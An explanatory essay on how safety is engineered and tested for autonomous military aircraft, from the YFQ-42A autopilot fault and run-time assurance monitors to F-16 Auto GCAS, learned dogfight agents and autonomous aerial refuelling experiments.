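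Trimble's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) describes the autopilot as a non-linear inversion design, which helps to explain why such a figure matters. This kind of software starts with the desired motion and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control positions that should produce it. To take an invented example, if a jet weighs 4,000 kg but the model has it at 3,600 kg, the software will calculate the lift that a 3,600 kg jet needs to pull 3 g, and the real jet will pull only 2.7 g. An error in the centre of gravity can be worse, because it changes how far the nose moves for a given movement of the controls. When General Atomics announced the fix, it did not say how large the YFQ-42 error was or how it got into the software.

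David Alexander, the president of the company's aircraft business, told Trimble that its standard autopilot had flown about 9.3 million hours on nearly 700,000 sorties. That autopilot is for long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A has a new one, built for sharp turns, with limits on each command that have to change with speed. The standard autopilot's record is therefore good evidence of the engineers' ability, but almost no evidence of the new autopilot's reliability. The YFQ-42A had made about 43 flights. Even if all of them were perfect, the failure rate could still be up to about 7% per flight, by the calculation used earlier for clean test records.

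The YFQ-42A crashed because of a fault in its flight autonomy, not its mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Flight autonomy is supposedly the mature layer, but it failed here because the software was new, even though the task was old. People tend to worry about the "AI pilot" and take the autopilot for granted.

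Col. Helfrich defended the programme as one set up to learn by "failing forward", and the Air Force prefers to accept risk in testing rather than in operations. That seems right for a prototype flying over a desert with no one on board, but it is a weaker defence when crewed aircraft are close by. By September the FQ-42A was already flying with Air Force fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*).

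### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Run-time assurance, the safeguard suggested earlier for neural networks, works as a cycle:

1. The untrusted controller, perhaps a neural network, flies the aircraft and issues commands.
2. A monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify, reads the aircraft's position and speed and predicts what happens next.
3. If the prediction breaks a limit, such as a minimum distance from another aircraft, the monitor cuts the controller off.
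4. A backup controller, also simple and verified, flies a known manoeuvre such as slowing down or turning away.
5. When the aircraft is safely clear, the monitor gives control back.

The arrangement works only if control switches to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft. A monitor that triggers the switch only when the aircraft reaches the limit will detect the breach too late to prevent it.

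Say an unmanned jet is approaching a crewed one from behind, closing at 20 metres per second, and must never come nearer than 50 metres. The backup can reduce the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second. Bringing it to zero takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 20²/4, or 100 metres. Detecting the problem and switching over takes another second, during which the gap shrinks by 20 metres. The monitor must therefore act at

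50 + 20 + 100 = 170 metres.

At 60 metres the jet would still be legal, but it would be too late to save it. Doubling the closing speed to 40 metres per second nearly triples the switching distance, to 50 + 40 + 400 = 490 metres.

Even a switching distance of 170 metres can be too short, because it assumes that the closing speed stays constant during the one-second delay. An untrusted controller might be accelerating the aircraft. If the closing speed rises by 2 metres per second during the delay, the gap shrinks by 21 metres and the backup then needs 121 metres, which raises the required switching distance to 192 metres. Errors in measuring the gap increase that distance further.

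A monitor that intervenes at half a kilometre makes close formation impossible, so designers can't use a margin that large. If the monitor returned control as soon as the prediction looked safe, the controller could make the same approach again, and the aircraft would rock back and forth as control passed between them. The monitor therefore waits for some extra clearance before returning control, and designers may also have it lock out a controller that repeatedly trips the limit.

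The monitor depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. If it had used the same wrong weight and centre of gravity as the YFQ-42A's autopilot, it could have predicted a recovery that the jet was unable to fly. It needs measurements and a model that don't share the controller's errors. It also needs enough height for the aircraft to recover, which an aircraft doesn't have just after take-off.

### The F-16's last-second pull-up

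The best evidence that this idea works comes from a crewed aircraft, the F-16, on which the US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The pilot is the untrusted controller in the cycle described above. Fighter pilots fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long, and a spoken warning doesn't help a pilot who has passed out.

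The developers gave the system three priorities, in strict order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent the crash. A system that caused accidents would be worse than none, so this one does not intervene when its data are unreliable. Not impeding the pilot ranks above preventing the crash because pilots would switch off a system that took the controls during ordinary low flying, and it could then prevent no crashes.

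The second priority determines when the system acts. The software repeatedly simulates a single recovery, in which the jet rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g, and compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. As long as the recovery would clear the ground, the system does nothing, even if the dive looks alarming. When the predicted path touches the margin, the system flies the recovery at once. An alert pilot would nearly always have pulled up by then, and so rarely notices the system. Pilots can also override it.

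A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 177 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up from that dive takes roughly 450 metres, and a second spent rolling upright brings the total to about 630. If the system only warned the pilot, who took two seconds to react, the warning would have to come some 350 metres higher, where it would often go off when the pilot was in full control. An automatic system can step in later than a warning would have to sound, which is a large part of why pilots tolerate it.

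In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a supersonic dive. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive, and he regained consciousness. By mid-2019 the system had saved eight pilots in seven aircraft, and the count has since passed ten. Each save involves a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The count doesn't show how often the system fails to act, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

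Auto GCAS is also a narrow system. It works from a map of fixed terrain, and it doesn't operate with the landing gear down, since a landing looks much like a collision with the ground.

Engineers applying the idea to an unmanned jet could reconsider the second priority, because there is no pilot on board to disturb. They could let the monitor act earlier, though it would then interrupt the mission software more often.

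### Learned controllers in a real dogfight

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified to fly under experimental software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test learned air-combat agents. An agent here is a program that practised in simulation, over a very large number of fights, until it found manoeuvres that won. (Air combat mixes flying with choosing how to attack, a problem for later. These tests involved no weapons.)

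The agents sent commands to a conventional flight-control system rather than moving the control surfaces directly. Their commands were subject to limits on height, speed and load. The agents also had to obey the training rules that human pilots follow in practice fights, including a minimum distance from the opponent. Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could disconnect the agent at any time.

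Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software. It began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The organisers did not publish who won.

At 1,200 miles per hour an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in a little over a second. A safety pilot has hardly any time to notice a bad turn and disconnect the agent, so when the aircraft were closest, the limits and the build-up of earlier flights probably gave more protection than the pilot did. The software also kept changing, so 21 flights without a takeover is weaker evidence than it sounds. The tests did show that a learned controller can fly hard manoeuvres near a crewed aircraft within such limits. Before 2022 the case for this rested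 on simulations.

TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* points out that the two aircraft exchanged data throughout. The agent always knew its opponent's position from this data. An enemy won't share its position, and a friendly aircraft can't if its data link is down. The Air Force has since planned to fit the X-62A with a radar.

Later tests involved teams of aircraft and longer distances. In a Navy test over a California sea range in December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two real BQM-177A target drones to defend patrol areas (Southern Maryland News Net). The F/A-18 directing them and the two adversaries were all simulated, so the drones could collide only with each other. Shield AI says the same software flew several CCAs in formation in October 2026, using tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled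 Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes this as a first for the programme.

### Keeping wingmen apart

TWZ reports that the US Marines still find it challenging to keep unmanned wingmen from hitting the crewed aircraft they accompany. This is harder than the X-62A's dogfight, in which the aircraft had two safety pilots on board and the opponent had agreed to the rules.

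Industry has worked on automatic "sense and avoid" systems for decades, and the Marines are fitting one to their MQ-9 Reaper drones. TWZ notes that most of this work concerns controlled airspace, where traffic is fairly orderly. The aim there is to keep unrelated aircraft far apart, and one American standard treats two aircraft as too close when they are within roughly 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. Wingmen may deliberately fly much closer than that, so a system with civil settings would sound the alarm throughout the flight.

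A wingman therefore needs to know its leader's position much more precisely, and the obvious way to get it is a data link. If messages stop, the software could assume that the leader is holding its last speed and direction. But a leader that starts a 5 g turn at that moment will be about 25 metres from the predicted position after one second and about 100 metres after two, by which time the 50-metre limit in the earlier example would no longer be reliable. The monitor has to allow for the sharpest turn the leader could make, either by keeping the wingman farther away or by having it break away quickly whenever messages stop. A breakaway is safe only if no other aircraft is in the way, and the leader's pilot, who may be evading a missile, can't be expected to keep track of that.

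Keeping aircraft in separate blocks of height avoids most of this risk, but it restricts what a wingman can do, and aircraft still have to cross between blocks on the way in and out. On-board cameras or radar would give a second source of position data if the link failed, though clouds, glare and blind spots limit them.

Richard Rusnok of the Marine Corps' Cunningham Group told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Marines plan to spend the next couple of years showing that their version of the XQ-58 Valkyrie, with landing gear added, is safe and effective to fly. They are working separately to add the mission systems, he said. The Air Force has gone further. Pictures in Trevithick's *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026) show both of its new CCA types already flying beside F-35s. The Air Force chose Exercise Emerald Flag as the CCAs' first large-scale exercise,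 according to Trevithick's *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (2026).

Boeing used the same exercise to test software that lets a crewed aircraft direct an MQ-25A. It installed the software on two crewed propeller aircraft, Satam reports, so people on both could see outside. Boeing plans to move the software to the MQ-25A and the Super Hornet after more testing.

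## How an aircraft docks with a tanker by itself

Air-to-air refuelling moves fuel from a tanker to a receiver while both are flying, almost always by one of two methods. In the flying-boom method, standard in the US Air Force, an operator on board the tanker steers the tip of a rigid telescoping pipe into a socket on the receiver. In the probe-and-drogue method, standard in the US Navy, the tanker trails a hose with a basket (the drogue) on the end, and the receiver pushes a rigid pipe (the probe) into the basket. *Progress in modeling and control of probe-and-drogue autonomous aerial refueling* (Ren and Quan, 2024) adds a hybrid that fits a drogue to a boom, and rates probe-and-drogue as the hardest of the three.

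In boom refuelling, an unmanned receiver mostly has to hold the right position behind the tanker while someone else makes the connection. *Comparison of Feature Point Extraction Algorithms for Vision Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2014) describes the receiver moving from a pre-contact position behind and below the tanker to a contact position much closer in, then staying within a small region there. Engineers showed fairly early that software can do the receiver's part, in two tests that passed no fuel. *Autonomous Airborne Refueling Demonstration, Phase I Flight-Test Results* (Dibley, Allen and Nabaa, 2007) mentions a November 2005 test in which a simple control system kept a Learjet and a small transport aircraft close enough to their set positions for boom refuelling, both in straight flight and in a turn. Two years later, Boeing (2007) reported that its software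 had guided a Learjet, standing in for a drone, up to a KC-135R tanker and moved it between positions there.

With a drogue, the receiver has to hold its position as well as it would with a boom, and also hit a target that swings on a hose. Li and colleagues credit the boom with faster fuel flow, a higher success rate and less sensitivity to bad weather. But the drogue's equipment is compact enough to hang under a fighter, and the Navy's aircraft already have probes, so the MQ-25A uses a drogue.

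### The tanker's half of the job

An unmanned tanker is easier to fly than the receiver because it holds a steady speed and height while the receiver makes the precise movements needed to dock. However, the tanker's software must also manage the hose within its limits.

Hansen, Murray and Campos (2005), in *The NASA Dryden Flight Test Approach to an Aerial Refueling System*, measured the speed limits of a refuelling pod under an F/A-18. A small turbine in the airflow powered the hose reel, and below about 175 knots it turned too slowly to move the hose. At high speed the drogue trailed close to the tanker and retracted fast, sometimes striking the aircraft. The team therefore let the crew extend the hose at up to 250 knots but retract it only at up to 210. At 30,000 feet a receiver could connect at up to 280 knots. After refuelling at more than 210 knots, software flying such a tanker would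 have to slow the aircraft before reeling in the hose.

When the probe makes contact, it pushes the basket forward and the hose goes slack. The reel must wind in the slack quickly, or a wave can run along the hose and whip the end about, sometimes hard enough to break the probe. Pilots call this hose whip. It is more likely when the receiver closes too fast, so preventing it depends on both aircraft.

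### From rendezvous to disconnection

The flight programme that Dibley and colleagues describe, which NASA flew for DARPA, gives a good picture of the sequence. An F/A-18 with a crew on board played the part of the drone behind a Boeing 707 tanker. (On the last flight it caught the basket on two of six attempts, a result that belongs with the other flight tests.)

1. **Rendezvous.** The receiver finds the tanker and joins it. In the NASA flights a pilot did this by hand, flying to a trail position about 21 metres back and 3 metres down. The software could take over only inside a box extending 25 feet (7.6 metres) either way from that point, and only with a working data link and healthy systems.
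2. **Pre-contact.** The receiver moves up to 20 feet (6.1 metres) behind the basket and waits. At first it lines up with the basket's estimated position. Once the camera has locked on to the basket, the receiver follows its actual movements from the same distance.
3. **Closure.** The receiver approaches at 1.5 feet (0.46 metres) per second, so the last 20 feet take about 13 seconds.
4. **Contact.** The probe enters the basket, a coupling grips it and a valve opens. If the probe misses, the receiver backs off and can try again.
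5. **Fuel transfer.** The receiver holds its position behind the tanker while fuel flows, following it through any turns.
6. **Disconnection.** The receiver slows slightly, the probe pulls free, and the aircraft moves clear. A breakaway can replace this step at any time and has its own rules.

During the fifth step, the receiver keeps getting heavier and its centre of gravity may shift. The YFQ-42A's autopilot got both weight and centre of gravity wrong before the aircraft crashed. An autopilot that depends on an accurate model of the aircraft has to keep that model up to date while the aircraft is attached to the tanker.

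### Why the last metres are hard

The basket has no engine and usually no means of steering. Hansen and colleagues proposed that engineers could work out its position by adding up the separate effects of speed, height, the drogue's condition, whether the hose is full, the tanker's type and weight, and the receiver's approach. The tanker's wake and ordinary turbulence keep the basket moving around that position.

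The receiver's approach causes the most trouble. An aircraft's nose pushes air aside, as a boat's bow pushes water, and this bow wave pushes the basket away just as the probe arrives. *Terminal Iterative Learning Control for Autonomous Aerial Refueling under Aerodynamic Disturbances* (Dai, Quan and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations of the forces on the basket. While the receiver waited 5 metres back, these forces came mainly from the tanker's wake and turbulence. As it closed in, the bow wave added a large force. That force depends on the probe's position relative to the basket, so every correction the receiver makes also moves the basket.

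Dai and colleagues approximate the effect with a simple formula. In one dimension it becomes

shift of the basket = m₀ + m₁ × miss + random movement

where the miss is the gap between basket and probe at the moment of arrival, m₀ is the shift when the probe arrives dead centre, and m₁ is negative because the push weakens as the basket moves away. To take invented values, let m₀ be 0.6 metres and m₁ be −0.2, and ignore the random part. If the probe aims at the place where the basket hung before the approach, the miss equals the shift, and the formula gives 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5 metres.

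Pilots learn to allow for the basket's movement when they aim, and the software in this study imitates them. After each attempt, it moves its aiming point part of the way towards where the basket ended up. In the invented example, moving it by half of each miss gives successive misses of 0.50, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.10 metres. In the full simulation, the first attempt missed by 0.5 metres, when the permitted error was 0.15 metres. The second attempt also failed, and the next two succeeded. Over many more simulated attempts, the success rate passed 90%.

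The method's main attraction is that it needs no detailed model of the airflow. However, it learns from failed attempts, and a real receiver would make those behind a tanker, often one with a crew. Engineers can reduce the number of failures by starting with an offset from earlier flights or from pilots' experience. Random movement remains a problem because the software can't learn to correct for a gust that won't recur. When Dai and colleagues added a gust of 5 metres per second, the next attempt failed even with a good starting offset.

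A NATO refuelling manual cited by Dai and colleagues warns that chasing the drogue, or basket, is dangerous because it can lead the receiver to overcontrol. An aircraft moves sideways by banking, and it takes time to bank and then more time for the bank to move it. The receiver simulated by Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, needs about 1.4 seconds to complete 63% of a commanded change in bank. A command for two degrees of bank would therefore shift it about 4 centimetres after one second, 24 after two and 71 after three. The basket in the same simulation swings from one side to the other in a little over three seconds, so a receiver that banks towards it would be moving fastest when the basket had already gone the other way.

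Slowing down helps only partly. According to Dai and colleagues, the probe has to arrive at roughly 0.5 to 1 metre per second to open the valve safely, so the receiver can't approach very slowly and wait for the basket to settle around the probe.

### Finding the basket

Three kinds of sensor tell the receiver where it is, and each leaves a gap.

Differential satellite positioning compares the signals that the tanker and the receiving aircraft pick up from the same satellites. Most of the errors affect both aircraft equally, so they cancel when the software subtracts one position from the other. The system in NASA's flights had a typical error of about 9 centimetres sideways and 11 vertically, but it measured the distance between the aircraft, not to the basket. It also needs a data link, an enemy can jam the satellite signals, and the tanker overhead can block or distort them.

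Hansen and colleagues considered solving this by putting a satellite receiver on the basket, but decided against it. The receiver would have needed either a battery, which would add weight and might change how the basket moved, or a power cord run through a hose full of fuel. It would also have had to survive repeated knocks from the probe, and the team would have needed extra flights to prove that it could. They instead used cameras to study how the basket moved.

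Inertial sensors measure the receiver's rotation and acceleration many times a second without any outside signal, but small errors build up over time, so other sensors have to correct them. Inertial sensors also provide no information about the basket.

That leaves the camera, which can see the basket directly. In the simulation by Jang and colleagues, a neural network finds five points in each image, the centre of the basket and four points on its rim. The software knows that the rim is 1.1 metres across, so it can work out the distance from how large the rim appears:

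distance = focal length × true diameter ÷ apparent diameter

With a focal length of 1,616 pixels, the rim's apparent radius is about 146 pixels at 6.1 metres, and a one-pixel error in that radius changes the estimated distance by about 4 centimetres. At 30 metres the radius is only about 30 pixels, so the same error changes the estimate by about a metre. The camera is therefore most useful in the last few metres, where the tanker is also most likely to block satellite signals.

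A sharp camera image can still produce a poor estimate of the basket's position. Quan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Image Based Visual Servo Method for Probe-and-Drogue Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, point out that small errors in the camera's calibration or mounting distort the three-dimensional estimate. Their method avoids the estimate by steering the aircraft to keep the basket at a chosen point in the image. It assumes that the camera sits at the tip of the probe, whereas NASA's F/A-18 carried its camera in the cockpit. The method relies on lights on the basket, which the camera loses sight of at the moment of contact, so the software then keeps the aircraft moving forward at a set speed.

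### How a Kalman filter combines the sensors

A Kalman filter merges these measurements into one running estimate. Many times a second, it uses a model of how things move to predict where the basket should be now and to calculate how uncertain that prediction is. It then compares the prediction with each new measurement and moves the estimate towards the measurement, by a larger amount the more precise the measurement is.

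Suppose the filter predicts that the basket is 6.00 metres away, with a typical error of 0.20 metres, and the camera gives 6.30 metres, with a typical error of 0.10. The weight on the camera is

0.20² ÷ (0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.8

so the estimate moves 80% of the way, to 6.24 metres. Its typical error falls to about 0.09 metres, slightly better than the camera alone. If the camera loses the basket for a moment, the filter goes on predicting, and the uncertainty grows until the next good image.

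Jang and colleagues use an extended Kalman filter, which applies the same idea to curved relationships by treating them as straight over short intervals. The filter tracks 13 numbers, including the basket's position and speed relative to the tanker, the gap between probe and basket, and the receiver's attitude and airspeed. Satellite positioning, the camera and the aircraft's instruments supply ten measurements.

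The filter's uncertainty estimate is only as accurate as the error figures engineers give it. If the neural network misidentifies a patch of glare as the rim, and the filter is still set up for a camera accurate to a few centimetres, its position estimate will move most of the way to the wrong answer and its uncertainty estimate will be small. Jang and colleagues trained their network on computer-generated images, so their results don't show how well it would work with real glare, rain or a dirty lens.

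Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Refueling the RPAs* quotes an estimate that docking probably requires knowing the probe's position relative to the drogue with centimetre-level accuracy. The requirement is much tighter than the width of the basket, which is more than a metre, because error in estimating position is only one of the things that can make the probe miss.

### Spending 39 centimetres

Jang and colleagues treat the size of the basket's opening as the limit on total docking error. They simulate an F-14B fighter behind an Airbus A330 tanker at 22,000 feet and 183 metres per second. Each run begins with the fighter about 100 metres back. Satellite positioning guides it to a point roughly 6 metres behind the basket, and a camera then supplements the satellite data for the docking.

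The steering software uses model predictive control. It predicts the rest of the approach with a simplified model of the aircraft, searches for the commands that give the best predicted path within set limits, and sends only the immediate command to the autopilot. It repeats this every quarter of a second with new measurements. The commands are for roll, pitch and airspeed, so an ordinary autopilot still moves the control surfaces.

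The aircraft won't follow its plan exactly, and the software can only estimate where the basket is. An ordinary version of this controller accepts any plan that ends inside the opening, so the aircraft will often miss when the plan ends just inside the rim. The researchers therefore reserve part of the opening for each source of error and require the plan to end in the part that is left.

The calculation starts with a half-width of 0.389 metres in each direction, which matches half the side of the largest square that fits inside a ring 1.1 metres across. It then subtracts one allowance for estimation error and another for motion. The motion allowance is about 2.06 times a typical spread of 0.13 metres. If the spread followed a bell curve, this allowance would cover about 96% of cases.

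| Metres from the centre | Sideways | Up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the opening | 0.389 | 0.389 |
| Reserved for estimation error | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| Reserved for motion | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Left for the planned path | 0.003 | 0.029 |

(The sideways column is off by a millimetre because of rounding.) The plan has to end within 3 millimetres of the centre line because other errors could use up nearly the whole opening. The aircraft itself is not expected to be that accurate, but the software has no reason to aim anywhere but the middle. If the estimation error were half a centimetre larger, the combined errors could exceed the opening.

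The spread of 0.13 metres is a design target, set at one third of the half-width, not a measurement. The researchers checked mathematically whether the aircraft could achieve it without banking too much, given how much the starting positions vary and how the basket moves. It could, with roll commands that typically varied by up to about 2.4 degrees. When they limited this variation to 2.1 degrees, a plan could leave a sideways margin of 3 centimetres but not 5. A 5-centimetre margin was possible at 2.4 degrees.

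In the same calculation, differences in starting position faded as the receiver steered towards the basket, while the effects of disturbances along the way built up and caused most of the motion near contact. Making the receiver wait for a better starting position would therefore gain little.

### Turning past errors into an allowance

The 0.118 metres for estimation error comes from conformal calibration, a way of turning a record of past errors into an allowance without assuming that they follow a bell curve. The researchers ran seven simulated approaches with a simpler controller. A simulator supplies the true position of the basket, so they could see how wrong each estimate was. They kept 481 errors from close to the basket, ranked them by size and took the 434th smallest as the limit. About 90% of the recorded errors were no larger. (They measured size in three dimensions at once, then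 drew a box around the result to get separate figures for each direction.)

The method is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the next error comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the limit, whatever the distribution of the errors. This is because it is equally likely to take any of the 482 places in the new ranking.

The guarantee holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't meet this condition. Errors from the same approach resemble each other, since a camera that reads slightly to the left in one frame will probably do so in the next. The 481 errors came from only seven approaches, so they contain much less information than 481 unrelated errors would. The finished controller also flies differently from the one that produced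 the data, so its camera views the basket from different positions. A version of the theorem covers such cases by subtracting a penalty from the 90%, but nobody can calculate the penalty here.

The researchers tried to keep it small by using realistic approaches and picking a random tenth of the samples from each, which spaces them out in time. They then checked the limit on one further flight, where 716 of 790 errors (90.6%) fell within it. That is reassuring, but another flight might give a noticeably different figure. Even a perfect guarantee would leave one estimate in ten outside the limit.

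### What the margins gained, and what they cost

To test whether the margins help, Jang and colleagues compared four versions of the controller: one with no margins, one with a margin only for estimation error, one with a margin only for motion (with some control authority held back for corrections), and one with both. They ran each version through 50 simulated dockings, using the same set of starting targets and basket movements. They counted a run as centred if the probe crossed the plane of the basket within 0.30 metres of the basket's centre.

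| Controller | Centred crossings | Median error | 90th-percentile error | Average sideways error | Roll activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margins | 34 of 50 | 0.231 m | 0.403 m | −0.180 m | 0.22° |
| Estimation margin | 38 of 50 | 0.230 m | 0.373 m | −0.141 m | 0.25° |
| Motion margins | 43 of 50 | 0.176 m | 0.304 m | −0.042 m | 0.33° |
| Both | 45 of 50 | 0.175 m | 0.286 m | +0.014 m | 0.48° |

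Most of the improvement came from the motion margins. Adding the estimation margin hardly changed the median but slightly reduced the worst cases. With 50 runs each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as 34 against 45 but could easily produce 43 against 45, so the evidence that conformal calibration adds anything to the motion margins is weak.

The average sideways error suggests why the margins helped. Without them, the receiver passed an average of 18 centimetres to one side of the centre, probably because the controller's settings discourage large commands and any plan ending inside the opening was acceptable. The margins forced the plan to the middle, and the bias nearly vanished. Penalising misalignment more heavily might achieve some of this more simply. The researchers kept all such settings the same to isolate the effect of the margins, so the comparison doesn't show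 how a controller with margins would perform against a better-tuned one without them.

The typical size of the roll commands more than doubled, to half a degree, with most of the increase near contact. That is still small compared with the 10 degrees available to the controller, but more rolling in the last metres is a real disadvantage when the basket responds to the receiver's nose. The longest calculation took 126 milliseconds on the desktop computer that ran the tests, about half the time available, though a computer certified for flight would probably be slower.

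With 45 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 78% and 97%. Even 50 successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, by the rule for tests without failures.

The simulation also leaves out several things that make the real task hard. The air is calm and the tanker flies straight and level. Random forces move the basket by about 10 centimetres in each direction, but their strength stays constant throughout the approach, so the basket doesn't move away as the receiver's nose arrives, the effect Dai and colleagues found so troublesome. Each run ends when the probe crosses the plane of the basket, so it involves no coupling, hose whip or fuel. The study is good evidence that reserving room for error improves aim under these conditions, but it does not show how often docking would succeed in flight.

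### When the probe is far from the centre of gravity

Helicopters also refuel by probe and drogue, but their geometry makes docking harder. The probe's tip has to be well forward of the centre of gravity, the point about which the aircraft rotates. If the tip were 4 metres ahead of that point, each degree of pitch would move it up or down by about 7 centimetres. A helicopter also has to lower its nose to speed up, which lowers the probe just as the pilot is trying to move it forward. At 110 knots, the speed of the simulated tanker, the helicopter is close to its maximum speed and has little control to spare.

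A standard controller steers the helicopter's centre of gravity, and the probe moves with it. *Autonomous helicopter aerial refueling* (Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra, 2025) describes a controller that uses the position and speed of the probe tip instead. In 50 simulated docking attempts with a Black Hawk model and crosswinds of up to 5 knots, this raised the success rate from 38% to 74% and reduced the average error from 0.22 to 0.14 metres. An attempt succeeded if the probe came within 0.2 metres of the drogue.

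They also proved a bound on the error, which a count of successes can't provide. It says that however the drogue and the helicopter move, the gap between the intended and actual positions will eventually stay below

(δ_D + δ_R) ÷ K

as long as two accelerations stay within limits. Here δ_D is the largest unpredicted acceleration of the drogue, δ_R is the largest unpredicted acceleration of the probe caused by the helicopter's rotation, and K is the weakest setting for how strongly the controller responds to a position error. With their values of 0.18 and 0.51 metres per second squared and a K of 0.37, the result is just under 1.9 metres. (The paper gives it as 1.8.) None of the 50 simulated runs exceeded the bound.

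The 1.8-metre bound is nine times the error allowed for a docking. It shows that the probe will stay near the drogue, which is useful when rotor blades are nearby, but not that it will go in. The bound is loose because it assumes the worst possible disturbance, always acting in the worst direction. Reducing it to 0.2 metres would take a controller that responds about nine times as strongly, but Jayarathne and colleagues warn that very strong responses push the controls to their limits and increase δ_R, so the bound would start to grow again. The proof also assumes that the helicopter produces the commanded acceleration exactly and instantly.

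Most of the uncertainty in the formula comes from the helicopter, whose rotation contributes 0.51, compared with 0.18 from the drogue's movement. Steadying the helicopter, or mounting the probe closer to its centre of gravity, would therefore help much more than steadying the drogue.

The success rates in these studies don't show that the fighter's software is better than the helicopter's, because each study defines success differently. Jang and colleagues count a crossing within 0.30 metres as a success, Jayarathne and colleagues require 0.2, and Dai and colleagues require 0.15. The best controller in the fighter study had a median error of 0.175 metres, so it would have failed more than half the time under the 0.15-metre limit.

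### Steering the basket instead

All of these methods improve the receiver and leave the basket passive. The alternative is to steer the basket with small control surfaces. *Modeling of a Controllable Drogue and Simulation of Hose-Drogue Refueling Systems* (Nio, Zou and Liu, 2024) reports that a steerable basket reduced the effects of both the bow wave and turbulence in simulations. *A Cooperative Control Method for Wide-Range Maneuvering* (2024) reports a simulated basket that could move over a range of more than 6 metres and follow a changing path to within 0.1 metres.

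A basket that holds still, or moves to meet the probe, would make the receiving aircraft's task more like flying behind a boom. It would need motors and fins on the end of the hose, however, and the objections that Hansen and colleagues raised to putting a satellite receiver there (weight, power and repeated knocks) apply to those too. Even a passive basket can swing into the receiving aircraft, but a faulty controller could steer a movable one into the canopy or engine intake, so the tanker's basket-control software would need the same kind of scrutiny as the software steering the receiving aircraft.

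## Refuelling in flight tests, and the case for its safety

Most of the docking methods described so far have worked only in simulation. Real aircraft have docked under software control since 2006, but there have been few flight tests, and in most of them a person was flying one of the two aircraft.

### An F/A-18 that flew itself into the basket

In NASA's 2006 flights, an F/A-18 with two people aboard stood in for a drone. The pilot handed control to the software behind the tanker, and a flight test engineer moved the software from one phase to the next and could order the aircraft to back away. Equipment faults cut short the first three flights behind the tanker, so the camera did not lock on to the basket until the last flight. All six refuelling attempts took place that same day.

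Dibley and colleagues count two captures, three misses and one "false miss". The software registered a capture only if the probe stayed within 24 centimetres of the basket's centre over the final stretch. The test pilot had suggested this radius, expecting it to give a 90% success rate. The false miss came on the second attempt, when the jet's bow wave pushed the basket up and to the right, the probe lagged behind, and the software declared a miss. While the jet was still slowing, the probe slid 15 inches into the basket, which centred itself. The software then backed the jet out of what would have been a good connection.

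The team preferred this error to having the software wrongly register a capture. After a capture, the jet moves another 10 feet forward to the refuelling position, so a false one would drive the aircraft towards a loose basket.

The real misses happened mainly because the controller was too gentle. Nearly all of its pitch commands were too small for the F/A-18's own control stick to have registered. While connected, the jet also flew 5.5 to 8.5 feet too low, because the software kept it at the height where the basket had been hanging. Pilots judge by eye how far to rise as the hose winds in and its angle changes. A jet that stays low bends the hose at the coupling, which can damage the probe or pull the basket off. Dibley and colleagues mention no transfer of fuel.

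The second phase went much better. In a release reprinted by DefenceTalk, DARPA reported ten more flights by 2007 and several control methods, the best of which connected on all 18 attempts in level flight. The basket sometimes moved as much as five feet. The jet also made contact in turns, which pilots normally don't attempt, and took on fuel both in turns and in level flight. A NASA pilot was still on board and, according to DARPA's *Autonomous high-altitude refueling*, set the conditions and monitored safety.

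DARPA credited better video processing and software that anticipated the basket's motion. On one approach the jet followed the basket through a full three-foot swing in the last two seconds and stayed within four inches of its centre. Chasing the basket is dangerous for a pilot, but software that predicts the swing can start its correction earlier. The test pilot, Dick Ewers, called the final version "better than a skilled pilot". Eighteen successes out of 18 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%, by the earlier calculation for clean records. The perfect record also slightly overstates reliability, because it comes from the best of several methods, which DARPA could identify only after seeing the results.

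### Two Global Hawks that never touched

In DARPA's next project, neither aircraft had anyone on board. Two of NASA's Global Hawks, high-altitude drones with very long wings, flew in formation over California between January and May 2012, according to NASA (2012). Reversing the usual arrangement, the receiver flew in front and trailed the hose while the tanker followed with the probe, so the tanker did the precise flying.

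On the ninth and last flight, at 44,800 feet, the probe was within 100 feet of the basket for most of two and a half hours. The Engineer's *Test shows in flight refuelling capabilities of HALE aircraft* notes that this was the first time the aircraft had flown close enough together to measure how much they affected each other. The aircraft did not make contact, and engineers tested the fuel system only on the ground.

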